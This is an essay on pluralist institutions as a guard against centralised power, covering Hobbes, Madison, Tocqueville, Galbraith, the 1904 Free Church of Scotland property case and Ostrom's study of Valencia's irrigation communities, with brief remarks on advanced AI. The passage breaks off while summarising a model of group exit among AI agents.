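# Pluralist institutions as a guard against centralised power, and whether they can last under advanced AI

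## What a pluralist order is and what it is meant to prevent

A pluralist order is a society in which many partly independent bodies hold authority and none has authority over everything. These bodies include national and local governments, as well as associations, which are lasting groups with their own members, purposes and rules, such as churches, companies, trade unions, universities and professional societies. A bishop ordains priests, a medical board licenses doctors and a judge sentences burglars, and none can do the others' work. People value such bodies for many reasons, most of them unrelated to politics. The political reason is that a society with many of them is hard for anyone to take over.

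A pluralist order guards against centralised power, where one person or organisation can settle any question in the society and nobody else can refuse or overrule the decision. An elected body can hold this kind of power, as well as a dictator. After independence, Virginia's elected legislature took executive and judicial power in addition to its own, and Thomas Jefferson, who had been governor there, complained that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". James Madison quoted the complaint in *The Federalist 48* (1788) while arguing for the proposed constitution of the United States.

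### The case for a single authority

Monism, the opposite view, holds that all legitimate authority in a society comes from one source, usually the state. *On the Reemergence of Political Pluralism*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, traces it to three philosophers. Aristotle held that politics aims at the most comprehensive good and so has authority over every other activity. Thomas Hobbes expected divided sovereignty to end in civil war. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that loyalty to a church or a private association weakens loyalty to the republic.

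Of these, the argument about civil war bears most directly on whether power can stay divided. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes treats the causes of a state's collapse as diseases. Dividing the sovereign power is one of the worst, "for Powers divided mutually destroy each other". If a church claims the right to declare what is sin while a king claims the right to declare what is law, the church is legislating too, because sin, for Hobbes, is the breaking of law. Every subject then has two masters and cannot obey both when their commands conflict. Hobbes considers a government that needs an assembly's consent for taxes, one man's command for the army and a third body's agreement for new laws to be three factions sharing a country, and thinks it will usually fail for lack of money. Outsiders make such divisions worse, as when the Pope backed Archbishop Becket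 against Henry II and the French backed the barons against King John.

Hobbes mentions corporations only briefly, in a sentence that also complains of towns large enough to raise and pay for an army. He famously calls corporations "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater", like worms in a man's entrails. His concern is clearer from nearby passages, which discuss monopolists who collect the state's treasure and Julius Caesar, who won over an army and then made himself master of Rome. Hobbes was worried about groups and individuals with their own money, soldiers or followers, and some of them do become dangerous.

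The French premier Emile Combes went further at the start of the twentieth century: "There are, there can be no rights except the right of the State". John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest and one of the English pluralists, quoted this with horror in *Churches in the Modern State* (1913). The pluralists argued that associations have a life of their own which no state grants them. Combes's claim doesn't depend on any danger of civil war, so under it even a peaceful monastery has no more standing than a rebellious baron.

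Pluralists can answer that the problem of two masters arises only where both claim the last word on the same thing. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the US Supreme Court refused to let Oregon force all children into public schools, but it accepted that a state may require every child to attend some school. Parents and the state both had authority over the same child, and the court drew the line between them. *On the Reemergence of Political Pluralism* concedes a good deal to Hobbes. A pluralist state still has a monopoly of legitimate force, settles disputes between other bodies and protects individuals from abuse by their own groups. Figgis also wanted a strong power above the groups to keep them just.

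A state strong enough to settle disputes among churches, companies and unions is probably strong enough to absorb them. Something has to restrain it, and a legal promise may not be enough.

### Madison: ambition against ambition

Madison had seen such promises fail in the American states. Most state constitutions marked the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts, but relied on what he called "parchment barriers" to protect them. Virginia's constitution expressly forbade mixing the three, but its governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for staying in office, so nobody could effectively object when legislators began deciding court cases. In Pennsylvania, an official Council of Censors reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated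 the right to trial by jury and had altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Madison was an advocate picking his examples, and he acknowledged that the war explained some of these breaches, but both parties on the council accepted most of the facts.

The remedy that Madison set out in *The Federalist 51* (1788) relies on motives instead of boundaries. It has several parts:

- The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Judges are a partial exception, since they need special qualifications. Once appointed for life, though, they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.
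- Each branch needs legal means of resisting the others, and the people in it need a personal reason to use them. A senator who wants to be important has a reason to defend the powers of the Senate. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."
- Branches are not equally strong. The legislature alone can reach into people's pockets, so the constitution splits it into two chambers with different modes of election.
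- Power passes first to two levels of government, state and federal, and each level then divides its share among separate branches. Madison called this a "double security".

This arrangement is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to have good character. It also answers Hobbes's worry that rivalry would tear the state apart, since it accepts that the parts will be rivals and uses their rivalry to keep each within its limits.

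Madison also argued that the makeup of society guards against oppression. In a large country with many economic interests and religious sects, a majority can seldom form to oppress everyone else, because too many groups with different aims would have to agree. This protection matters because separating the branches of government may not be enough. If officeholders care more about their party than their office, one party can control every branch even though the branches remain separate. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in the early 1830s, reported in *Democracy in America* that once an American party became dominant, its supporters filled every post and all public authority passed under its control.

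### Tocqueville: many associations, each with a partial claim

The losers in that situation need a base outside the government. Tocqueville found one in the American habit of forming associations. In 1831 a private citizen of Massachusetts proposed in the newspapers that opponents of the tariff on imports should send delegates to Philadelphia. More than two hundred came. They debated in public for ten days and issued an address declaring that Congress had no right to make a tariff. The convention couldn't repeal the tariff, but it could show how many people opposed it, work out their arguments and weaken the moral authority of the majority. Tocqueville was nervous about the convention and thought it had probably prepared the way for open revolt against the tariff laws the next year. He still defended free association, despite its dangers, because he thought an unchecked majority was more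 dangerous.

Tocqueville thought democracies need associations to do what nobles once did. Nobles held their positions by birth, so a king could not dismiss them at will, and they did much of the work of governing. Equality removes the nobles and leaves each citizen to face the state alone. Tocqueville argued that an association can take their place because a government cannot quietly crush a wealthy and well-connected body, and by defending its own rights such a body "saves the common liberties of the country". He relies on self-interest here much as Madison relies on ambition.

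Tocqueville feared a gentler danger than the one Jefferson described. He imagined an elected government that looks after everyone's security, pleasures and inheritances, and regulates society through small, uniform rules until people lose the habit of acting for themselves. He thought "tyranny" was the wrong word for this power, which would not need violence and would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". Elections would continue, but people who were out of practice at running anything would choose their rulers badly.

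Associations keep people in practice, and they also divide the claims on a person among several bodies. The Cosmos Institute, in *When Decentralization Fails*, reads this division as the centre of Tocqueville's argument: each association has limited jurisdiction, and people belong to several at once, so someone treated badly by one can appeal to another. A union, for example, may call its members out on strike but has no say over their marriages or religion.

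The number of associations is a poor measure of how free people are. Tocqueville thought many European political societies of the time were worse than the governments they attacked, because their members gave up their own judgement and obeyed a few leaders like soldiers. Members of American associations worked towards a common aim but kept their own opinions about how to reach it. If a country has a dozen associations of the obedient kind, each is a small despotism, and the country might be heading for civil war.

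### Galbraith: organised power on the other side of the table

Madison and Tocqueville wrote mostly about governments. By the middle of the twentieth century, large companies had become a comparable worry. In *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), John Kenneth Galbraith recalled that for well over a century economics textbooks had relied on competition among many sellers to protect consumers and individual wage earners from monopoly. He challenged this view in *American Capitalism* (1952), starting from the fact that giant firms had replaced small ones in much of the economy. Econlib's biography, *John Kenneth Galbraith*, summarises the reassuring part of his argument, which was that large unions offset the power of large firms and that the competing centres of power protected consumers.

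Countervailing power is Galbraith's term for the ability of one organised body to resist or bargain with another. It comes from being able to withhold something, and no constitution has to assign it. A firm can replace one worker who refuses a low wage, but it cannot easily replace its whole workforce at once. The publisher's summary of Galbraith's *American Capitalism* gives a second example, the chain store, which it describes as the best answer to the market power of big food companies. A buyer for hundreds of shops can insist on a lower price, while a village grocer has to pay the price asked.

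The chain store is a less convincing example today. Walmart, itself a chain store, was the world's largest company by 2021, with 2.3 million employees. *Wealth and Power* (Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, 2023) reports that it spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying in the United States over a decade, and that it lobbied against a higher federal minimum wage. An organisation large enough to check another's power can also become a power that needs checking. This dual role is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use big institutions as a defence against big institutions. Two large organisations may also find it easier to make a deal at the expense of smaller parties than to fight each other. A later assessment, *Galbraith and Economic Power*, credits Galbraith with seeing how unequally power was distributed but judges him too optimistic that either markets or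 government could counter corporate power.

### Dispersing power as the point of democracy

For Madison, Tocqueville and Galbraith, divided power protects something else, such as liberty or fair prices. Samuel Bagg's doctoral dissertation in political science, *The Dispersion of Power* (2017), instead makes dispersing power the guiding aim of democratic politics. People usually explain the value of democracy by saying that it shows equal respect for each person's autonomy, so improving it means making citizens' influence ever more equal. Bagg calls this idea equal agency and grants that it has done a great deal of good, but rejects it as the highest principle. One reason is that it relies on a picture of the individual self that Bagg thinks biology and cognitive science undermine.

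On the alternative view, democratic institutions are valuable because they resist state capture, in which a group uses public power for its own ends. The same standard applies to the economy. Bagg ends by defending a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, in part because it would give people more bargaining power.

Spreading resources among individuals can weaken the guard against centralised power if it removes the only organised groups able to resist a ruler. In the tenth century a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to wealthy nobles, and presented the law as protection for the poor. Bennett and colleagues think he more likely wanted to keep land from aristocrats who might challenge the throne. The law kept wealth more widely spread, but it probably also made the emperor safer. A pluralist order therefore needs resources to be widely held and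 some of the people who hold them to be organised.

### Why decentralisation is not enough

Decentralisation moves decisions from a large unit to smaller ones, whereas pluralism limits what a unit of any size can decide about a person. The two often go together, and people often equate them, but a small community can govern itself and still be unfree. The Cosmos Institute credits this insight to Tocqueville, who saw how hard neighbours can press one another to conform.

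In seventeenth-century Connecticut, for example, citizens elected their governor, and towns chose their own magistrates and levied their own taxes. The colony's code of 1650 made church attendance compulsory and prescribed death for blasphemy and for worshipping any other god. The people living under these laws had voted for them, and despite all this local democracy, a dissenter had no other authority to turn to. Madison similarly predicted that in a state as small as Rhode Island, a majority left to itself would repeatedly oppress the minority.

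This counts against proposals to hand everything to local assemblies. The American social theorist Murray Bookchin wanted municipal assemblies to oversee both administration and economic life, with sovereignty always staying local. The Cosmos Institute objects that Bookchin had no way to stop an organised or articulate minority from taking over an assembly. It prefers a tradition that includes Tocqueville, the American federalists and Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share water and pasture. The institute is arguing for its own programme of professional and civic bodies, but the objection holds without it, because a village where one assembly controls everything is still a monist order, however small.

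### Four questions to ask of any institution

The legal status of a church, company or court isn't enough to show whether it limits central power in practice. Asking four questions will uncover most of the other relevant facts.

1. What does the body hold that a ruler needs? It might be money, labour, expertise or the trust of a population. A body with nothing to withhold can protest, but it has little to bargain with.
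2. Who can overrule it? If the government can do so at will, the body's independence lasts only as long as the government's patience. If nobody can, Hobbes's complaint begins to look reasonable.
3. Can its members leave? Exit protects the people who go, and the threat of it puts pressure on those who run the place. *On the Reemergence of Political Pluralism* presumes that enforcing basic citizenship and exit rights will usually be protection enough against abusive groups. That is a large presumption where leaving means losing a livelihood or a family.
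4. Could it become the ruler itself? Money, armed force and obedient members all help a body to resist a government, and would help it to replace one.

Advanced AI matters here because some of the old limits on central power were practical. Tocqueville thought that no ancient sovereign could have managed every detail of an empire, partly because he lacked information and partly because the administrative system was too crude. AI may loosen those limits for companies as well as states, and so change how large an organisation can grow before it becomes unmanageable. It may also reduce the number of people whose work and obedience a ruler needs, which would weaken their power to refuse. The Cosmos Institute points out that a handful of companies control the most powerful models.

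## The Free Church of Scotland case and the independence of associations

In August 1904 Britain's highest court awarded the entire property of one of Scotland's largest churches to a small minority that had refused to join a merger. A year later Parliament redistributed it. Neither the judges nor the politicians wanted to run the church, so the case is a good test of how independent an association can be under an ordinary, fairly well-meaning state.

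### The union of 1900

The Free Church of Scotland began in 1843, when a large part of the established Church of Scotland walked out over the right of lay patrons to choose parish ministers. Its founders kept the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from 1646. They also kept the "Establishment Principle", the belief that the state should support a national church. Thomas Chalmers, who presided over their first General Assembly, said that "we quit a vitiated Establishment, but would rejoice in returning to a pure one". The United Presbyterian Church opposed any state establishment of religion and took a more liberal view of the Confession.

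The two churches still spent decades trying to unite. Talks opened in 1863 and collapsed ten years later. According to Frank Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, each church then passed a Declaratory Act, formally stating how it understood the Confession, to make agreement easier. Predestination was an obstacle. The Confession teaches that God chose some people for salvation and foreordained others to everlasting death. In 1892 the Free Church declared that it did not teach "the foreordination of men to death irrespective of their own sin". Donald Macfarlane, the minister of Raasay, was so angry about this that he left with two others and founded the Free Presbyterian Church.

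The Free Church's General Assembly approved the union in 1900 by 643 votes to 27, according to The New Schaff-Herzog, a religious encyclopedia. The Free Church brought 1,077 congregations into the new United Free Church and the United Presbyterians brought 590, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *United Free Church of Scotland* (1911). The minority resolved to carry on as the true Free Church. When its members arrived at the Assembly Hall to continue their meeting, they found locked gates, two policemen and a janitor with instructions to keep them out.

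People disagreed about how small the minority was. The Secretary for Scotland put it at 27 ministers and 2,743 members (Hansard, *HL Deb 31 July 1905 vol 150 cc840-82*). Four days later another peer claimed that it had between 170 and 180 organised congregations (Hansard, *HL Deb 04 August 1905 vol 151 cc231-8*). Part of the gap may arise because the minority was strongest in the Highlands, where many regular worshippers were "adherents" who had not formally become members.

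### The judgment of 1904

In December 1900 the minority sued for all the old church's land and funds. It argued that donors had given the money in trust to a church with particular doctrines, and that the United Free Church no longer held those doctrines. Two Scottish courts rejected the claim. The House of Lords, then the final court of appeal, had to hear the case twice because one of its six judges died before they reached a decision. Seven judges heard it the second time, and the minority won by five to two.

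The church was not a corporation and could not own property in its own name. Trustees held its property and had to use it for the purpose for which donors gave it. The judges therefore had to decide whether that purpose was to support a church that taught certain doctrines or to support the Free Church whatever its members came to believe.

Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, took the narrower view. He said a court had no business judging whether a doctrine was sound, and people could change their beliefs as they liked. But when earlier members had left money for an object, "their successors have no right to change the object endowed". He identified that object from the Confession and from Chalmers's address, which the Free Church had circulated to win support. He concluded that the new church had departed from the founders on establishment and predestination. He also thought the union had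 avoided the disagreement instead of settling it, since each side had kept its own view and accepted wording loose enough to cover both.

The majority also answered the claim that the church had changed its position by the proper procedure. Under the Barrier Act of 1697, a General Assembly needs the consent of most presbyteries, the church's regional courts, before it alters the constitution. Lord Davey replied that the Act regulates an Assembly's existing powers and adds no new ones. Lord Alverstone accepted that the Assembly could change doctrine, but not that it could destroy the church's fundamental principles.

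Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the Free Church had been from birth "a dead branch and not a living Church". Scottish Presbyterians had long claimed that their own church courts had final authority over doctrine, and the General Assembly had affirmed this in a resolution in 1838. Macnaghten reasoned that if the Free Church had inherited that authority, it could at least revise what its ministers had to sign. He mocked the majority for treating Chalmers's sermon like a prospectus inviting the public to invest in a company. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, cited the model trust deed that the Assembly had adopted in 1851, which placed the trustees under the Assembly's direction and expressly mentioned future union with other Christian bodies.

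Lindley's seems to me the best argument on the losing side, because it answers the majority on its own terms. He argued that anyone who gave under that deed had fair warning that a union might come. Alverstone replied that a power to unite could not include a power to hand the funds to a body that rejected the church's basic principles. Cranmer thinks the majority was right, since the founders had stated their commitments so plainly. They had, but it's less clear that they meant to stop their grandchildren from thinking differently. Lord Aberdeen told the House of Lords in 1905 that some of the donors were still living, and that he expected most of them to favour the union.

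The ruling mattered well beyond Scotland. The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) predicted that it would shock every Nonconformist (non-established Protestant) church in the kingdom. A dissatisfied minority might now go to court unless the church's deed clearly reserved the power to change its creed.

### Parliament divides the property again

The Free Church could not use most of the property it had won. The Secretary for Scotland valued the funds, not counting the buildings, at between £1.5 million and £2 million. Lord Robertson, one of the five judges in the majority, noted that the Free Church now had a very large sum for foreign missions and, as far as he knew, no means of running any. A Royal Commission reported in April 1905 that the Free Church could not carry out all its trusts, and in August the UK Parliament's *Churches (Scotland) Act,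 1905* became law.

The Act required five commissioners to allocate the whole estate in whatever way they thought "fair and equitable", and no court could review their decisions. A local church building would normally go to the Free Church if at least a third of the surviving members of its 1900 congregation had stayed with the Free Church. The commissioners also had to provide for the Free Church's students, its elderly ministers, and ministers' widows and orphans.

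Each church would hold its share under its own constitution. The United Free Church had meanwhile declared that it had the sole right to alter its constitution and its formulas of belief, so Parliament had effectively allowed the majority to change its beliefs, which the judges had refused to do.

Robertson agreed that Parliament had to act, but he objected to the method. He argued that the property belonged to the Free Church, so Parliament could fairly take only the part the church could not use. The bill instead treated the owner and the losing claimant as competitors. He also suspected that a coming general election had made members of the Commons more attentive to the church with more voters.

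The minority still did well out of the division. By 1908 it had more than 100 church buildings and, according to Free Presbyterian Magazine's *Notes and Comments* (1908), £484,508. The magazine belonged to the church that Macfarlane had founded, and its account, written with evident pleasure, adds that the United Free Church had offered £50,000 when it looked likely to lose. The United Free Church recovered the Assembly Hall, the main college buildings in Edinburgh and all the foreign missions.

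### Gierke, Maitland and Figgis: groups as real persons

The English pluralists thought the case revealed a mistake in how lawyers understood groups. According to the concession theory, a group exists in law only because the state has allowed it to, and its legal personality is a convenient fiction. The German legal historian Otto von Gierke rejected this in a history of German associations. He argued that a lasting fellowship has a common purpose and a will of its own, which are more than the sum of its members' purposes and wills, and that it can act and incur obligations as a body. On this view, the state recognises a group's personality rather than creating it, just as it recognises a newborn child's.

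Frederic William Maitland, a historian of English law, translated part of Gierke's work in 1900. He also explained why English lawyers had managed for so long without a theory of groups. Clubs, chapels and even the Stock Exchange could have trustees hold their property, without asking the state for a charter. This had protected many associations from official interference. But the Free Church case showed that the terms of a trust can also tie a group to its founders' intentions.

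John Neville Figgis used the printed record of the appeals in *Churches in the Modern State*. He complained that the judges had treated the church as a trust fixed to its original terms rather than as a society with a living will and the power to change. He wanted people to see the state as a *communitas communitatum*, a community of communities. *Figgis, John Neville*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that he compared the position of a group without legal recognition to that of a slave. Each group has its own government, with legislative, executive and judicial powers, and its authority comes from the consent of its members.

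The idea of group personality doesn't settle the Free Church case, though, because both sides claimed to *be* the Free Church. A judge who accepts that the church has a will of its own still has to decide whether 643 members of an assembly express it, or whether the 27 who kept the founders' doctrine do. Macnaghten and Lindley reached the result that Figgis wanted more simply, by looking at the church's history and documents to see who had authority to decide. A pluralist could defend that approach without believing that groups are persons, but it would still leave the minority with very little.

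### Laski and Cole: from churches to industry

*Church and State in Scotland*, an article on the Scottish church disputes, lists Harold Laski among the political thinkers the case influenced. Laski wrote about the walkout of 1843 in *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty* (1917) and extended the lesson to trade unions. He argued that the state is one association among several and has to earn obedience like the others. If a law commands one thing and a union another, nobody can tell from the constitution which one people will obey.

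In July 1915 about 200,000 miners in South Wales went on strike, although the government had used wartime powers to make the strike illegal. Prosecuting them all was impractical and the navy needed Welsh coal, so ministers settled largely on the miners' terms. Parliament was legally supreme throughout, but the government still needed the miners' cooperation to get coal.

G. D. H. Cole, a socialist writer, tried to design a constitution around this idea. He thought that nobody can represent another person as a whole, only a particular purpose that people share. A miner might want one person to speak for her about safety underground and another about schools or the price of bread. Cole's guild socialism would therefore have let the workers in each industry run it through a national guild, while other bodies represented people as consumers and residents. A joint body drawn from the main associations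 would have settled disputes between them. This design would have built the division of loyalties that Tocqueville described into the system of government.

Leaving a guild that covers a whole industry is harder than leaving a church. Someone who dislikes one Presbyterian church can usually find another nearby, but a miner who falls out with the only mining guild in the country may have to give up mining.

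### The need for a final arbiter

One obvious objection to the pluralists is that Parliament rescued the church. No bishop, union or learned society could have undone the judgment, and Hobbes would have said this proves his point about sovereignty. The longer-term effects look even worse for the pluralists. Cranmer thinks the case probably explains why three Methodist churches used an Act of Parliament to unite in 1907. The larger Methodist union of 1932 also rested on a statute, and the Methodist Conference needed another in the 1970s to gain responsibility for its own doctrine. Cranmer calls the modern Methodist Church "wholly a creature of statute", which is close to how the concession theory describes all groups.

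American law gives some support to the pluralists' answer to Hobbes, that an authority can have the final say on some questions without having it on all. *On the Reemergence of Political Pluralism* points out that the government cannot use anti-discrimination law to make the Catholic Church ordain women, and quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's view that courts "may not inquire into pervasively religious issues". In Britain, the Church of Scotland Act 1921 recognised that church's independence in spiritual matters. But when the church considered replacing the Confession as its main doctrinal standard in 1969, two senior lawyers disagreed about whether it could do so without Parliament. The church dropped the proposal, and no court had ruled on the point when Cranmer wrote his article.

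Limits like these depend on the arbiter choosing to respect them. The clause that kept the courts from interfering with the commissioners in 1905 would have worked just as well for a Parliament that wanted to ruin the United Free Church. The church's best protection was probably its membership of about half a million, because the people deciding its fate needed votes.

### Associations that oppress their own members

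An association can also oppress its members. In 1988 the Free Presbyterian Church suspended Lord Mackay of Clashfern from communion and from his position as an elder for six months, because he had attended requiem masses for two Catholic colleagues. As Lord Chancellor, he was then a cabinet minister and head of the judiciary in England and Wales. A pluralist might welcome the fact that his office gave him no special standing in his own church. Many members thought the church had behaved badly, and fifteen ministers and about a quarter of the membership left to form a new one.

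Leaving is harder for people whose work and home depend on the group. The Free Church split again in January 2000, when it suspended ministers who had joined a dissident association, and 22 of them withdrew. One, Graeme Craig, asked a civil court to review his suspension. He settled, dropping the case and paying up to £3,500 of the church's expenses. The church also pursued another minister, Maurice Roberts, for what it said was rent on the house that had come with his job.

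The political theorist Jacob Levy argues in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2015) that liberals cannot fully resolve this conflict. Those he calls rationalists look to the state to protect individuals from domineering families, churches and local elites, while pluralists look to those same groups for protection against the state. Levy thinks both dangers are real. A government strong enough to correct every abuse inside a church could also destroy the church, but one that never intervenes will leave some people unprotected from petty tyrants.

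Exit rights, the usual pluralist safeguard, fit Figgis's view that a group's authority comes from consent, but they do little for a child or for a minister in Roberts's position. The state can help by banning violence, requiring schooling and enforcing fair employment terms, though each rule reduces the group's authority. Levy thinks there is no formula for deciding how far the state should go.

### Why Laski gave up on pluralism

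Laski came to believe that economic class was a deeper problem than either side of this argument had recognised. In *A Grammar of Politics* (1925) he already gave the state a larger role in coordinating other associations. He became a Marxist during the 1930s, and in a new introduction to the book in 1938 he argued that the pluralists had failed to see the state as an expression of class relations. In his view, a state that protects the owners of industry needs supreme power to do so, and no theoretical argument against sovereignty would lead it to share that power with unions. He concluded that authority could be properly divided only in a classless society.

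He was right that the pluralists had said too little about differences in power between associations. Legal recognition doesn't make a chapel as powerful as an association of mine owners. But his new position required socialists to win and use the concentrated authority he had spent years attacking, which raises the question of how they would give it back.

### The four questions

The Free Church had little that a ruler needed. It had no soldiers, and the state could collect taxes and mine coal without it. The United Free Church at least had voters, which may explain why Parliament helped it so quickly. A small sect with the same legal problem might have waited years.

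Judges could overrule either church on property, and Parliament could overrule the judges, but judges and Parliament had much less control over belief. After the judgment, a United Free minister could still preach the same sermons, though he might soon lose the use of his church building.

Scottish Presbyterians were free to leave their church and often did, but taking the property with them was much harder. Whoever controls the buildings and pensions therefore has an advantage in any quarrel, because ministers and congregations have to weigh their convictions against losing both.

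The Free Church was in no position to rule, but its founders wanted the state's backing. Chalmers hoped that every public official would uphold Christianity, and the Establishment Principle would have funded one church with public money. A church with such support can become part of the central power it might otherwise restrain. By 1900 Scotland's Presbyterians had divided into several large bodies, none of which could plausibly claim to speak for the whole nation.

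## The irrigators of Valencia and rules made at several levels

Farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast, settle their disputes over water among themselves, whereas the Scottish churches had to take their property dispute to judges in London. The farmers have made written rules for sharing the River Turia since at least 1435, when 84 irrigators from two canals met in a monastery to approve a set. The system has outlasted monarchies, republics and a dictatorship.

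### Turns, guards and a Thursday court

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes a river that feeds eight main canals and about 16,000 hectares of farmland, most of it in plots smaller than one hectare. On seven of the canals, the farmers form separate communities, each with its own rules. Every two or three years they elect a syndic to run the canal and a committee to advise him. The syndic must own and farm land on the canal, so he suffers from a shortage like the other farmers. He hires guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canal.

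The right to water goes with the land. When the river is low, as it usually is, water passes down each canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer opens his gate when the water arrives, takes as much as his crops need without wasting any, and closes it again. If he isn't ready, he loses his turn. Nobody knows exactly when a turn will come, so farmers wait near their gates and watch whoever is ahead of them. This makes cheating difficult, because the next farmer in line has the most to lose from it and is watching. In a severe drought the syndic gives priority to the crops in most need and may limit how long each farmer can irrigate.

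The Tribunal de las Aguas, Valencia's water court, meets on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. A farmer can bring it a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or the syndic himself. The syndics are the judges, and they hear cases without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides on the spot, applying the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the decision. Afterwards the syndics may meet again to decide when all seven canals should change to low-water rules. Each canal therefore governs itself, and a body of the canals' own officers handles the matters they share.

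Ostrom's figures on cheating come from Castellón, a nearby town with a similar system, where the surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Around 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that the town's 1,000 or so households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded thefts amount to 0.8 per cent of the opportunities. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times that rate would be low.

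The fines were low too, usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Ostrom thinks the low fines helped. Most people will obey a rule if they believe others are obeying it, and a small fine is enough to show that someone is watching. A heavy fine might turn a farmer who cheated once, in a desperate week, against the whole system.

Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias*, describes canals governed by an elected but oligarchic board, with the municipal authorities also involved. A poor farmer may have had a vote but very little influence.

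### Why Alicante lost control of its dam

A king who wanted to run Valencia's irrigation would have needed to know whose onions were dying and whose turn came next. The farmers knew this, and he needed them to keep growing food. But similar knowledge did not protect farmers in Alicante, further down the coast.

Alicante's farmers had built the Tibi Dam in 1594, which doubled their supply of usable water, and they bought and sold hours of irrigation at auction. Ostrom reports a comparison by Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson that found Alicante's system the most efficient of the Spanish ones and Valencia's the least. But a dam, unlike a network of ditches and customs, is a single structure that a ruler can seize for its revenue. The crown took over the Tibi Dam in 1739 and kept it for a century. The farmers got it back in 1840 but waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers,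 and they lost that right again for a time around the Spanish Civil War. Valencia had no large dam upstream until the twentieth century, which probably made it a less tempting target.

Politics also helped. Eastern Spain belonged to the kingdom of Aragon, where by the end of the thirteenth century parliament could restrict the king's lawmaking. By the time a more centralised monarchy dominated Spain, the irrigation communities were already old and used to defending their rights.

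Valencia's farmers gain little protection from being free to leave, because they cannot move their fields to another river, so they put pressure on their officers through elections and public hearings. The court could hardly become a ruler itself, because it has authority only over water and, according to its website, Tribunal de las Aguas, its members must be farmers who cultivate their own land.

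### Eight principles for lasting commons

Ostrom compared Valencia with other long-lived commons, including Swiss and Japanese mountain pastures and irrigation societies in the Philippines. Their rules differed a great deal, but she found eight features that they tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
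3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who check for cheating are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, people organise these tasks in several layers, which Ostrom calls "nested enterprises".

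Principles 3, 4 and 6 limit central control most directly, because they let the users make rules, enforce them and judge disputes without a higher authority. Nesting removes a common reason for a takeover. When one canal's farmers leave too little water for another's, someone has to decide what happens, and if the farmers on both canals cannot do this together, a king or a ministry has a good reason to step in. Principle 7, like the independence of the Scottish churches, depends on the government's restraint. The other principles mainly protect the resource from ruin, though ruin would also give outsiders a reason to take charge.

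Valencia is an example of what political scientists call polycentric governance. In a 1961 article on American metropolitan areas, Vincent Ostrom (Elinor Ostrom's husband and colleague), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defined a polycentric system as one with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another. Whether they act independently in practice has to be checked case by case. They may compete, make contracts or take their conflicts to a shared authority, and their jurisdictions often overlap, as when a farmer answers to both his canal's irrigation community and the court.

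### Commons that failed

Ostrom also studied commons that failed, and politicians contributed to several of the failures. In Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village, families took turns at the best places to cast their large beach nets. The rotation worked well with about 20 nets. A 1933 law capped the number at the 32 already in use, but officials didn't enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. In the 1960s a businessman who had trouble buying shares in existing nets went to his member of parliament, and an official who had refused to register more nets then agreed to do so. The other fishers kept the new nets out of the rotation for a while. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed in the village for weeks to make sure that 24 new nets got their turn. By 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times a year.

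National governments did similar damage elsewhere. Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, and villagers who thought they had lost control of the trees began cutting them down much faster. Canada tried to write one set of rules for the fisheries along its whole eastern coast. Ostrom accepted that the deep-sea fishery needed national limits, because anyone could fish there. But inshore villages already had their own working rules, which the national policy threatened to destroy.

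Self-government can fail without much interference from above. In California's Mojave region, local people had courts, elections and a legal right to organise. Their water agency treated a vast area with 15 groundwater basins as a single basin, and dealt mainly with the largest users. Voters held recall elections, a lawsuit to divide the water collapsed in 1974, and nobody limited the pumping. Water users around Los Angeles had done much better by negotiating basin by basin.

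None of the failed cases met more than three of the eight principles. This is encouraging, but Ostrom drew the principles from her successful cases, so we should expect those cases to fit, and she called the list speculative. Her largest case involved about 15,000 users. Most of the lasting cases had stable populations, whose members expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. Chatbot users have much less reason than these farmers to care what other users think of them.

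### An experiment with AI agents

Valencia's farmers restrain their officers by watching them and voting. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) study a different restraint, the threat that members will leave, and calculate how large a group can grow before the threat stops working.

In their model, the members of a group split a fixed fee equally each round to keep the group running. One member, the centre, makes decisions for the others, the followers, who each lose a little by giving up control. The centre can exploit any follower by taking a set amount from them every round. Followers cannot leave until the end of a term of several rounds.

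A larger group is cheaper for everyone, but it also makes each follower less valuable to the centre. If the fee is *κ* and the group has *m* members, each pays *κ/m*. When one follower leaves, the centre's share rises to *κ/(m − 1)*, an increase of only *κ/(m(m − 1))*. The centre has a reason not to exploit a follower only if

*α δ^L κ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δ^L)*

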